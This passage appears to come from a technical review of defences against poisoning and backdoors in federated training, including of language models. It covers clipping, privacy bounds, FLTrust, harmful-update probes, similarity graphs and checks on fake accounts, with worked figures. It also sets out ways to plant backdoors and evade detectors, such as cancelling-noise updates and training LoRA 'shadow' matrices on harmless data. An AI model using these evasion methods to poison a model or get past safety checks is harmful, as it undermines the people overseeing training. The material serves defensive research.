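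Google states these guarantees in zCDP, written $\rho$, where a lower value means a stronger guarantee. With normally distributed noise, $\rho$ is half the square of the largest shift one client can cause, measured in standard deviations of the noise. For the next-word models of 2023, $\rho$ ranged from 0.25 for one version of the American English model to 1.86 for European Portuguese. Most recently, Daly and colleagues tested a new English model on 3.5 million devices. Its $\rho$ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use, and people typed as fast and corrected as many words with the new model as with the old one.

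In Gboard's new system, phones upload encrypted data before training starts, so the server can space out each phone's appearances. Over 5,000 rounds, each phone appeared at most 3 times, compared with up to 8 in the old system. The old system also favoured phones that were often available, so an attacker could presumably have gained influence by keeping phones plugged in all day. For a Japanese model, the number of phones contributing rose from 8.5 million to 17.8 million, which should also help with words that few people use.

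A $\rho$ of 0.215 means that one phone can shift the result by at most $\sqrt{2 \times 0.215}$ = 0.66 standard deviations, counting all its appearances. For $b$ phones the limit is 0.66$b$. Because the noise is normal, there is a sharper bound than the general one:

$$P_b \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(P_0) + b\sqrt{2\rho}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The table applies both bounds to a backdoor that would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. The first column of results assumes a strong textbook guarantee of $\varepsilon$ = 1 with a negligible $\delta$.

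| Bad clients | Highest possible chance, $\varepsilon$ = 1 | Highest possible chance, Gboard's $\rho$ = 0.215 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 7% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 96% |
| 14 | No limit | Over 99.9% |

The privacy guarantee is excellent against one or two phones but nearly worthless against ten. The new system trained one English model on 11.8 million uploads. If an attacker controlled 0.01% of them, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a practical maximum for altered updates, that would be 1,180 phones. Because the guarantee gives only upper bounds on influence, it can't rule out that ten phones could plant a backdoor, but it doesn't show that they could. The clipping bound weakens more gradually because it grows in proportion to $b$.

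More noise doesn't always give more protection. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) distinguishes a guarantee that an attack achieves little overall from a guarantee that a particular prediction stays the same despite the attack. Adding noise for stronger privacy improved the first guarantee but not always the second. Noise makes the model less accurate, and when the right answer scores only slightly higher than a wrong one, an attack can change the prediction more easily.

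Clipping can also be hard to enforce. In the method Xu and colleagues describe, the phone clips its own update. They promise privacy to clients that follow the protocol, but an attacker with altered software can skip the clipping. A server that receives individual updates can clip them again, but one that uses secure aggregation gets only the total, so it cannot do this. Sun and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs that an update is within the limit, though in 2019 none were efficient enough. Gboard's new system largely avoids the problem because the private training program runs entirely on the server and a phone supplies only data.

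### Noise that clients add themselves

Clients that don't trust the server can add noise to their updates before sending them. Each update then needs enough noise to protect its client, instead of noise being added once to the combined updates of thousands of clients. The survey *Federated and Transfer Learning* (2022) notes that this method needs many clients, each with enough training records, to reach good accuracy. It is therefore poorly suited to clients with small datasets.

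Such noise can also hide an attack. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers who added the required noise with attackers who didn't. Adding the noise weakened the backdoor but made the bad updates look like everyone else's, so filters missed them.

Li and colleagues then built an attack with both advantages. The bad clients add noise that cancels when the server sums their updates. In the simplest case, two clients are each meant to push the model by $v$. One sends $v + r$ and the other sends $v - r$, where $r$ is a random vector they share. Each update looks noisy, but the sum is $2v$. Across four image and text datasets, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences.

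Sampling noise could provide the same cover without differential privacy. If honest phones' updates are 59σ long because each phone has only 400 sentences, two bad phones can hide their push behind an $r$ of similar length. Norm clipping still helps, because $r$ counts toward the length limit. With a limit of 59σ and an $r$ of 50σ at right angles to $v$, each phone can push by at most 31σ.

### Clients that lie about their dataset size

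Federated averaging weights each client by the number of examples it reports. This is reasonable for honest clients, since an update based on more data is less noisy. But *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that a server that can't look at the data has no effective way to check the number. Norm clipping doesn't fix this, because a client with a small update can still dominate the mean if it reports enough examples.

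Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, cap the reported sizes. The server assumes that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of clients are bad and chooses the largest share of the total weight, $\alpha^*$, that its aggregation rule can tolerate from them. It then looks for the highest cap $U$ at which the largest $\alpha m$ clients together hold no more than that share:

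$$\frac{\text{sum of the } \alpha m \text{ largest values of } \min(n_i, U)}{\text{sum of all values of } \min(n_i, U)} \le \alpha^* .$$

Suppose nine honest clients report 20, 20, 30, 30, 50, 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples, and a tenth client falsely claims 10 million. To limit any one bad client to 25% of the total weight, the server can count at most 250 examples per client. The tenth client then counts for 250 out of 1,000, but the largest honest client also drops from 500 to 250. To limit two bad clients to a combined 25%, the server has to lower the cap to 50, so the client with 500 examples counts for no more than a client with 50.

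Portnoy and colleagues tested capped client weights on a model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's works, with each speaking part as a client. When one attacker claimed to have 10 million examples and the server weighted its update by that number, accuracy quickly collapsed, even with a weighted median or trimmed mean. With capped weights, both rules withstood attacks by 10% of clients. Without an attack, capped weights did about as well as uncapped ones, but ignoring dataset sizes reduced accuracy, most of all with the median.

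The benefit of weighting clients by dataset size depends on how unequal the datasets are. If every phone holds a few hundred sentences, the server loses little by weighting them all equally, as Google's private training method does. No phone can then gain influence by overstating how much data it has. Hospitals differ far more in size, but a consortium may be able to check their reported dataset sizes by other means.

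Later work makes the weights more flexible. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) has the server learn the weights along with the model, subject to a cap on each. Because honest updates scatter by about $\sqrt{d/n_i}$, *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) allows clients with small datasets to lie farther from the others before it limits their influence. On its own, this would let a client gain influence by claiming to have little data. But if the server also weights clients by dataset size, a client's maximum influence is proportional to $n_i \times \sqrt{d/n_i}$, or $\sqrt{n_i d}$, so claiming less data reduces it.

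Methods of this kind limit the influence of a distant update but do not remove it. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, argue that this leaves a bias, and propose a rule that gives no influence to updates beyond a certain distance. They report better results than competing rules on three image datasets. However, the rule also excludes an honest client's update if it is beyond that distance.

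### A median with a default

Clipping limits the length of a whole update. The regularised median from *Robust Sparse Voting* limits what one voter can do to a single score, even one on which nobody else has voted. For votes $\theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$ on one alternative, the result is the number $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_i |z - \theta_i| .$$

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, the default, and the pull gets stronger with distance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

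$$z = L \times (\text{votes above } z - \text{votes below } z) ,$$

unless the result coincides with somebody's vote. Each voter can therefore move it by at most $L$, however extreme the vote. With $L$ = 1, the rule works out as follows.

| Votes | Ordinary median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|
| One vote of 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 30 votes of 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 200 votes of 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 votes of 80 and 40 malicious votes of −100 | −100 | −10 |
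| 200 votes of 80 and 40 malicious votes of −100 | 80 | 80 |

A single vote with a value of a million would also give 1. The result stays near zero until enough people have voted. It then understates what honest voters think until there are so many honest votes that the default and the 40 malicious votes no longer matter.

Allouah and colleagues add a second rule that becomes an ordinary mean when there are enough votes. It clips each vote to a range around a regularised median and widens the range in proportion to the number of voters. The wider range is safe because each vote counts for less when there are more voters. If all scores lie between −100 and 100 and $L$ = 1, the rule gives exactly the mean with 800 or more voters. Unlike a median, it then gives full weight to honest minorities.

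Either rule could in principle combine updates, with "leave this parameter alone" as the default. If only two phones sent a change to a parameter, it would then hardly move. But a vote happens once, while training has thousands of rounds, and a bad client in every round could move the parameter by another $L$ each time. To prevent this, the server would have to limit the model's total movement from some trusted starting model. The limit of $L$ per client also applies to each parameter separately. One client could move all 1.4 million parameters of the early Gboard model by $L$ at once, a total distance of nearly 1,200$L$, so the server would still need to clip whole updates.

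### Fewer trained parameters

In the ratio for clipped updates, $\alpha\sigma\sqrt{d/n}/\|\mu\|$, reducing the number of parameters $d$ has the same effect as increasing the number of examples per client. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves a striking result of this kind for linear and logistic regression. There are $H$ honest examples and $P$ poisoned ones, and the server combines their gradients with a clipped mean or a geometric median. If the honest inputs point in all directions equally and the model has at least

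$$d \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

parameters, then, given enough data, attackers can almost always make any model they like a stationary point, which means that training stops if it gets there. For 1% poison, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters.

To attack linear regression, the attackers choose a target model, generate random inputs and label them with that model's predictions. The poisoned examples then all have zero gradient at the target. The honest examples' gradients still move the model towards the true one, but with so many dimensions, nearly all of each gradient points in irrelevant directions. Hoang shows that, after normalisation or clipping, the average honest gradient is at most $12/\sqrt d$ of the maximum length of a single gradient, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With 1.7 million parameters that is less than 1%, so poisoning about 1% of the examples can keep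 the model at the target.

Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters trained on web data are highly insecure, but the theorem's other conditions are hard to meet. For 1.7 million parameters, it requires about 150 billion honest examples. A variant requires fewer honest examples but more poisoned ones. With 600 million honest examples, the number of sentences in Gboard's early training, attackers would need about 67 million poisoned examples, or 11% of the honest total. The proof also doesn't show that training will reach the attackers' target.

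The theorem treats each example separately, as if every client held just one. If each honest client averaged over $n$ examples before the server clipped its update, the updates would point closer to the right direction, and the ratio above implies that the threshold for $d$ should rise about $n$-fold. Hoang doesn't prove this. Experiments on synthetic data and small images did show the expected trade-off, in which a smaller model is less vulnerable to attack but can also learn less.

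A server can also keep all the parameters and change only a few per round. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) clips the updates, averages them, and applies only the $k$ largest entries of the result. The idea is that attackers mostly need to change different parameters from the honest majority, and the entries for those parameters are rarely among the $k$ largest. The server saves the entries it leaves out and adds them to the next round's total.

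In tests with models of 6 to 40 million parameters, the method reduced accuracy by at most 1%, and on handwritten characters it cut the attack's success by more than 97%. One set of image experiments came close to the conditions on phones, with 100,000 devices holding 5 images each and 2% of the devices bad. Another had 1,000 devices with 50 images each, but it also differed in the share of bad clients and in how the images were divided, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of small datasets.

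The theoretical support is weaker. Panda and colleagues bound the distance between the poisoned model and a clean one, and the bound contains the factor

$$(1 + 2kc)^{\Lambda} ,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the sum of all the learning rates and $c$ measures how sensitive the gradients are to changes in the model. Without the top-$k$ step, $d$ takes the place of $2k$. For $c$ = 1/4, their value for a one-layer network, $k$ = 10,000 and $\Lambda$ = 10, the factor is about $10^{37}$. For 7 million parameters without the top-$k$ step it would be about $10^{62}$. That is an enormous improvement between two bounds that are both useless in practice.

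Rare words are probably a weak point. If 50 clients in 100,000 mention the bakery, the entries for its name will seldom be among the largest. They can build up in the saved remainder over many rounds until the server applies them, but so can consistent changes from bad clients.

### LoRA

Fine-tuning with LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters much further. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters had only 3.4 million to train. With 500 examples per client, the scatter $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ is 4,000σ for the full model and 82σ for LoRA, although σ may differ between the two.

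Differential privacy adds noise to every trained parameter, so the total length of the noise grows with $\sqrt d$. By reducing the number of trained parameters, LoRA would make the noise nearly 50 times shorter for the same limit and noise multiplier. Daly and colleagues have so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters in Gboard's new system. A LoRA update would be within that size, but running the 8-billion-parameter model it adapts would probably require graphics processors, which the system doesn't yet use.

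Clipping is less straightforward with LoRA because the model's weights change by the product of two small matrices, $BA$. If the entries of $B$ are already large, a short update to $A$ can change the model a great deal. Limiting the length of the LoRA update therefore limits the change in the model only indirectly.

The experiments by Tao and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues also give little reason to rely on LoRA alone, because their attacks worked even though clients trained only LoRA matrices. A backdoor may need only one suitable direction, and 3.4 million parameters allow many. Neither group ran the same attacks with full fine-tuning, so LoRA may still have made them harder. Researchers could test this by repeating the attacks with LoRA matrices of several sizes and with all the weights trainable, while keeping the clients, their data and the clipping rule the same.

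## Trusted data and checks on participants

A server that has only the updates must evaluate clients by comparing them with each other. It can do better if it also has some clean data or examples of bad updates, or can identify its clients.

### A reference update from clean data

In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2020, the server collects a small clean dataset and trains on it every round, just as a client would. This gives a reference update, $g_0$. The server then weights each client's update $\Delta_i$ by how closely its direction agrees with the reference:

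$$c_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i\cdot g_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right),\qquad \text{result} = \frac{1}{\sum_i c_i}\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i .$$

An update gets a weight of 1 if it points in the same direction as the reference, and 0 if it is at right angles to it or points backwards. The server also rescales every update to the length of the reference, so a client gains no influence by sending a long one. FLTrust can work even when most clients are bad, because the server compares each update with its own update. But Liu, Shan and colleagues object in *LiD-FL* that the model's quality then depends on how representative the clean data are, and that representative data can be hard to gather.

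Suppose a model has one parameter for common English phrases and one for Scots. The server's clean text contains no Scots, so its reference update is (1, 0).

| Client | Update | Weight | Weight × rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes standard English | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Mixes English and Scots | (3, 4) | 0.6 | (0.36, 0.48) |
| Writes mostly Scots | (−7, 24) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Bad client | (4, −3) | 0.8 | (0.64, −0.48) |

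The result is (0.83, 0). The client who knows most about Scots gets zero weight, and the bad client cancels the other Scots writer's contribution. The bad client gets a high weight because its update matches the server's on English. Adding Scots to the clean text would help, but the server's operator can only fill gaps it knows about, and companies use federated learning largely to reach text they don't have.

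Small client datasets cause a separate problem. In the running example, with $d$ = 1.4 million parameters and $n$ = 400 sentences per phone, suppose again that the true gradient is σ long, and that the server has $n_0$ clean sentences from the same source. An honest phone gets a positive weight only if $\Delta_i \cdot g_0$ is positive. This product averages σ², but its standard deviation is

$$\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n\,n_0}+\frac1n+\frac1{n_0}} .$$

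The table shows the share of honest phones that would get any weight at all.

| Clean sentences on the server | 400 sentences per phone | 4 sentences per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 90% |

With 100 clean sentences, the weights are little better than random. The server needs more clean data when each phone has less data.

FLTrust can also give attackers far more weight than honest phones, even if the server has more clean data. An honest phone's update is nearly all noise, so its weight is tiny even when positive. An attacker who trains on a large amount of ordinary text can send an update with hardly any noise, which would get about 59 times the average honest phone's weight if the server has 10,000 clean sentences. Five such phones among 500 would hold 37% of the total weight, and they could then mix something harmful into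 their updates with only a modest loss of agreement with the server's update. These figures are calculated from a simplified model, but they suggest that FLTrust suits hospitals with large datasets better than phones.

### Training a detector on examples of bad updates

Tao and colleagues give the server a different kind of outside knowledge. Their defence, Safe-FedLLM, uses a small classifier, or probe, that has learned to tell harmful LoRA updates from harmless ones:

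1. Before training starts, the server simulates clients on harmless and harmful conversations and records their updates. It keeps only the changes to one of the two LoRA matrices, and only in the model's first layer, and scales each record to length one.
2. It fits a logistic regression to these records, which gives the probability that an update is malicious.
3. During training, it applies the probe to the clients' updates and reduces the weight of suspicious clients. If the average weight in a round falls below 0.2, it skips the round.

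There are three versions. One tests a client's progress after each local training step, and another tests only the final update. In the third, which worked best, every client also trains a second, "shadow" set of LoRA matrices, which the server tests but keeps out of the shared model. If the probe flags a fraction $\rho$ of the shadow's steps, the client's weight becomes $(1-\rho)^7$, so one flagged step in ten cuts the weight to 48%, and five in ten cut it to under 1%.

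On the combination of datasets described earlier, Llama with the shadow version answered 91.7% to 94.0% of harmful requests safely when two to five of the ten clients were malicious, according to the pattern matcher. With plain averaging and no malicious clients, it scored 90.8%. Qwen scored 97.9% with three malicious clients. The shadow version caught over 99% of malicious updates on Llama and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. The version that tests final updates wrongly flagged 2.5% to 17% of honest updates.

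A probe may catch updates that distance checks miss because it tests a direction specified in advance. Honest updates vary very little along any single direction, so even a modest shift along the tested direction should stand out.

However, the tests favoured the probe because it learned from different examples in the same four datasets that supplied the clients' data. An attacker with another kind of harmful text, or an honest hospital with unusual but harmless text, might get a very different score. Tao and colleagues say that a probe may transfer poorly to another model and that it requires clients to start from the same random LoRA values it was trained with.

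A client with altered software could also get around it in several ways. It could train the shadow matrices on harmless conversations and the real ones on harmful ones, because only the real ones affect the model. It could also leave the first layer unchanged and make the harmful changes in later layers. In the two versions without a shadow, the server fixes every client's weight after 20 of the 100 rounds, because the probe becomes less reliable as the model changes, so an attacker could train on harmless data for those 20 rounds and then switch to harmful data. Tao and colleagues tested none of these attacks. Their bad clients trained on harmful data but otherwise followed the procedure.

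Every client held 500 examples throughout, so the results don't show whether the probe still works when clients have only 20. The shadow also raised the GPU memory needed for training from 21 to 41 gigabytes in the test, which would exclude some honest participants with modest hardware.

### Treating agreement as suspicious

Chen and colleagues need no clean data or labelled attacks for their defence, FedGraph. They assume instead that bad clients with a common goal send updates that resemble each other more than honest updates do. The server does the following in each round:

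1. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates and links two clients if it exceeds 0.8.
2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else in the network.
3. It looks for a cluster that contains more than half of the clients, judged by these three numbers, and gives zero weight to clients outside it.

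The honest majority can end up in the same cluster without agreeing on anything. In one example from the paper, each of the four bad clients had links to the other three, while none of the six honest clients had any links. All six therefore had the same description, (0, 0, 0), which put them in the same cluster.

The table averages the results over five triggers, for the attack that makes LLaMA 2 insult its users.

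| Bad clients out of 10 | Bad updates caught | Honest updates rejected | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 12% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 85% | 7% | 16% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 6% | 38% | 7% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 2% | 68% | 0% |

A single bad client is hard to catch because no other bad client is sending similar updates. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little, since one client's attack is also weak. The result for three bad clients obscures a failure on one trigger, where the server caught only 17% of bad updates and the attack succeeded 34% of the time, slightly more often than under plain averaging. Two older filters that the group tried with four bad clients did far worse, catching 16% and 23% of bad updates while rejecting about half of the honest ones.

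According to the paper's abstract, attack success falls below 10%, but it was still between 29% and 50% in the test where attackers tried to make the model mislabel the sentiment of sentences. The success rate was usually about as high without the trigger, though, so the trigger had lost most of its effect.

Chen and colleagues didn't vary the amount of data per client, but the threshold of 0.8 suggests a possible problem when clients have little data. In the running example, two honest phones' updates would have a cosine similarity of about 0.0003, so no honest phone would have any links. That alone does no harm. But updates from bad clients with equally little data would also differ widely from one another, even if those clients all pursued the same goal. The bad clients might then have no links either and be grouped with the honest ones.

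Attackers could also create this scatter on purpose with the cancelling noise from *Your Privacy My Cloak*. The similarity of two updates $v + r$ and $v - r$ drops below 0.8 once $r$ is more than a third as long as $v$. Meanwhile, two honest clinics that treat the same rare disease might resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else, and lose their votes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, detection fell from 98% when the data was divided nearly evenly to 85% on average with the most uneven division, though the groups differed only in the length of the text.

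### Keeping several models

FedGraph needs an honest majority, which an attacker with enough fake accounts can take away. Earlier work on untrusted batches dealt with bad majorities by producing a short list of answers, at least one of them good. Liu and colleagues apply this idea to federated training. Their server keeps $q$ models instead of one, and each round goes like this:

1. The server picks one model and one client at random, and the client trains that model on its data.
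2. The server adds the result to the list, which now has $q+1$ models, and sends the whole list to every client.
3. Each client votes for one model. Honest clients choose the one with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
4. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

If a fraction $\gamma$ of clients is honest, the list needs at least $1/\gamma$ models, so with 14 honest clients out of 35 it needs at least three. After training there are four candidates. Any candidate with nine votes is certain to be kept, because four candidates with at least nine votes each would need 36 votes and there are only 35. If the 14 honest clients all vote for the same model, it is therefore kept however the other 21 vote.

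But honest clients may not agree if they have little data to judge by. Liu and colleagues assume that each client estimates a model's loss to within some margin with probability $p$, and their guarantee requires

$$\gamma\,p^{\,q+1} > \frac{1}{q+1} .$$

If 40% of clients are honest and there are three models, $p$ has to exceed 89%. A phone with a few validation sentences could meet this only with a wide margin of error, which adds to the error of the final model.

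Progress is also slow, because the best model improves only when the server picks both that model and an honest client. The probability of this is $\gamma/q$ per round, which is 13% in the example but one in 10,000 if only 1% of clients are honest and the server keeps 100 models. Each step relies on a single client, so nothing averages out that client's sampling noise.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on images with 35 clients, 60% of them bad. On handwritten characters, the best neural network on the list was 71% to 73% accurate under each of six attacks. Plain averaging, the median, the geometric median and norm clipping each fell to 5% or lower under at least one attack. Each client had roughly 1,150 images from the same source, so the experiment did not test the method with heterogeneous clients or very small datasets.

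All six attacks were designed to ruin the model's performance rather than plant a backdoor. Voting offers much less protection against a backdoor, because an honest client can measure only the loss on its own data. If no client's validation text contains the trigger, a model with a backdoor looks as good as a clean one, and clients may well choose it from the final list.

### When the server can't see individual updates

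All four methods require examining individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In a simple version of that protocol, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose the updates from phones A, B and C are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. A and B share 40, A and C share 7, and B and C share −25.

- A sends 0.9 + 40 + 7 = 47.9.
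- B sends 1.0 − 40 − 25 = −64.
- C sends 1.1 − 7 + 25 = 19.1.

The server adds these messages up and gets 3.0, the correct total, but it can't learn anything useful from the individual messages. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed number, so the server can't learn anything even from a message's size. It therefore can't compute an angle, run a probe or compare two clients. Liu and colleagues' method is even worse for privacy, because every client receives both the old model and the new candidate and may be able to work out the chosen client's update by subtracting one from the other.

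Cryptographic proofs can restore some of the lost checks. Each phone sends a commitment to its update. The server can't read the update from the commitment, and the phone can't change the update later, but the phone can prove statements about it. To enforce norm clipping, the phone proves that the squares of the numbers in its update add up to at most $C^2$. It must also prove that each number lies within a modest range, because otherwise a huge number could wrap round and look small. The server then checks that the total it received matches the commitments.

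The work of proving that an update is short enough grows with the number of parameters, so a phone training the early Gboard model would have to cover 1.4 million of them. A valid proof establishes only the update's length, so an attacker can still send any harmful update that norm clipping would allow.

In principle, a phone could also prove that its update agrees with a published reference. This is simpler to prove, because it involves only multiplying by known numbers and adding. But publishing the reference would show attackers exactly what to imitate.

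A compromise is to run secure aggregation separately within small random groups. The server receives each group's total and can apply a robust rule to the totals, as in bucketing, while each person's update stays hidden among perhaps ten others. Gboard's new system allows another approach, since a program on its secure hardware could examine each client's contribution without showing it to anyone at Google.

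### Training on a common corpus

The server faces these difficulties mostly because the data is private. Open pretraining projects, where volunteers train a language model on public text, don't have this problem.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion parameters that anyone with enough hardware could help train. The organisers divided about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly web text, into shards and assigned some to each participant. In every round, a participant trained for 30 steps on assigned text and uploaded a compressed update. A program called a validator then decided which updates to use:

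1. It ran quick checks on everyone, for example that the participant had started from the current model.
2. For some participants, it measured the model's loss on small samples of text before and after applying the update.
3. It made this comparison on both assigned and unassigned text. An update that helped more with unassigned text got a negative score, since its sender had probably copied someone else's work or trained on the wrong data.
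4. It combined the scores with a ranking built up over earlier rounds and selected at most 20 updates. The system then scaled these relative to their median length, so that no single one could dominate.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the validator selected 16.9. The organisers kept a few participants in reserve, so the difference doesn't measure cheating. Lidin and colleagues don't test the system against planned attacks. An attacker who trained properly on the assigned text but also added a backdoor might pass, because the scores measure only whether the model improves on ordinary text.

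By El-Mhamdi and colleagues' standard, these participants had even less data than phones. Each one processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, or one token for every 6,100 parameters, while an early Gboard phone had about one word for every 900 parameters. But the organiser can always give participants more text, and can test an update on the same text that supposedly produced it.

An organiser could repeat a participant's work and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. Repeating everything would double the computation, but spot checks need less. If the organiser repeats a random 5% of submissions, someone who cheats in every round has a 21% chance of escaping detection for 30 rounds and a 0.6% chance for 100. A cheating phone that takes part only once would escape 95% of the time, and the server couldn't repeat its work without its owner's messages.

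The training setup for Pluralis-8B limited what volunteers could tamper with. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 volunteer machines helped train this 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of public educational web text. The system split the model into seven consecutive stages, and each volunteer's machine held a copy of one middle stage. Separate programs called trainers read the text from assigned shards and passed the intermediate results from stage to stage. A volunteer running a stage therefore couldn't insert poisoned text, but could still return wrong results or wrong weights.

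Avraham and colleagues verified a volunteer's software before letting the volunteer join. The company's own machines ran the first and last stages and did the averaging that kept copies of a stage similar. A machine that joined with out-of-date weights did not affect this average for its first 500 steps. Machines also shut themselves down after certain errors, which protects against faults but not against someone who has disabled the shutdown.

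The system therefore relies heavily on the software check. Each machine counts the examples it has processed, and the average weights each machine's contribution by that count. A volunteer who got altered software past the check could inflate the count, just as a client in federated averaging can overstate the size of its dataset.

### Limiting fake accounts

Covenant-72B required each participant to have at least eight high-end GPUs and to submit useful work, so each extra identity was expensive to run. An account on a phone app may be free, so a service needs other ways to keep the number of bad clients from growing with the network.

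The most direct method is to check identities. A hospital consortium can do this through contracts, which its members hardly notice. For phones, a service can ask for a phone number, an identity document or a signed statement from the phone's security chip that the device is genuine and runs approved software. The chip's statement requires no effort from most users, but it can exclude people with old phones or alternative operating systems. Requiring identity documents excludes people who have none, and it identifies people who may have joined because federated learning promised privacy.

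Deposits are simpler, but they deter attackers only if the attackers expect to lose them. Suppose every account requires $20, refundable after a month. An attacker with 1,000 accounts has to lock up $20,000, but at an interest rate of 5% a year that costs only about $83. The server could confiscate deposits for outlying updates, but it can't reliably tell bad clients from unrepresentative ones, so it would also take money from honest people with unusual data, such as those who write in Scots. Even a refundable $20 is a much bigger obstacle for some honest people than for a well-funded attacker.

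Proof of personhood is meant to give each person one credential without revealing who they are. Some schemes scan people's irises, while others require everyone to attend gatherings held at the same time, so that nobody can attend two. With suitable cryptography, the server learns only that an account belongs to a person who has no other account. Honest participants have to provide a biometric scan or spend time at a gathering, and people can still sell or rent out their credentials.

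All of these checks also drive away some honest clients, which can make sparse coverage worse. In the bakery example, 50 honest clients and 100 bad ones mention a village bakery. If a check stops 90% of the bad clients and puts off 20% of the honest ones, 40 honest clients and 10 bad ones remain, so the honest clients regain their majority. But if it stops only half of the bad clients and puts off 60% of the honest ones, 20 honest clients and 50 bad ones remain, and the ratio of bad to honest clients rises from 2 to 2.5. A check improves the balance on a topic only if it removes a larger share of the bad clients than of the honest clients who write about that topic. The people most likely to avoid an identity check, such as migrants without papers, may also use a language that few other clients use.
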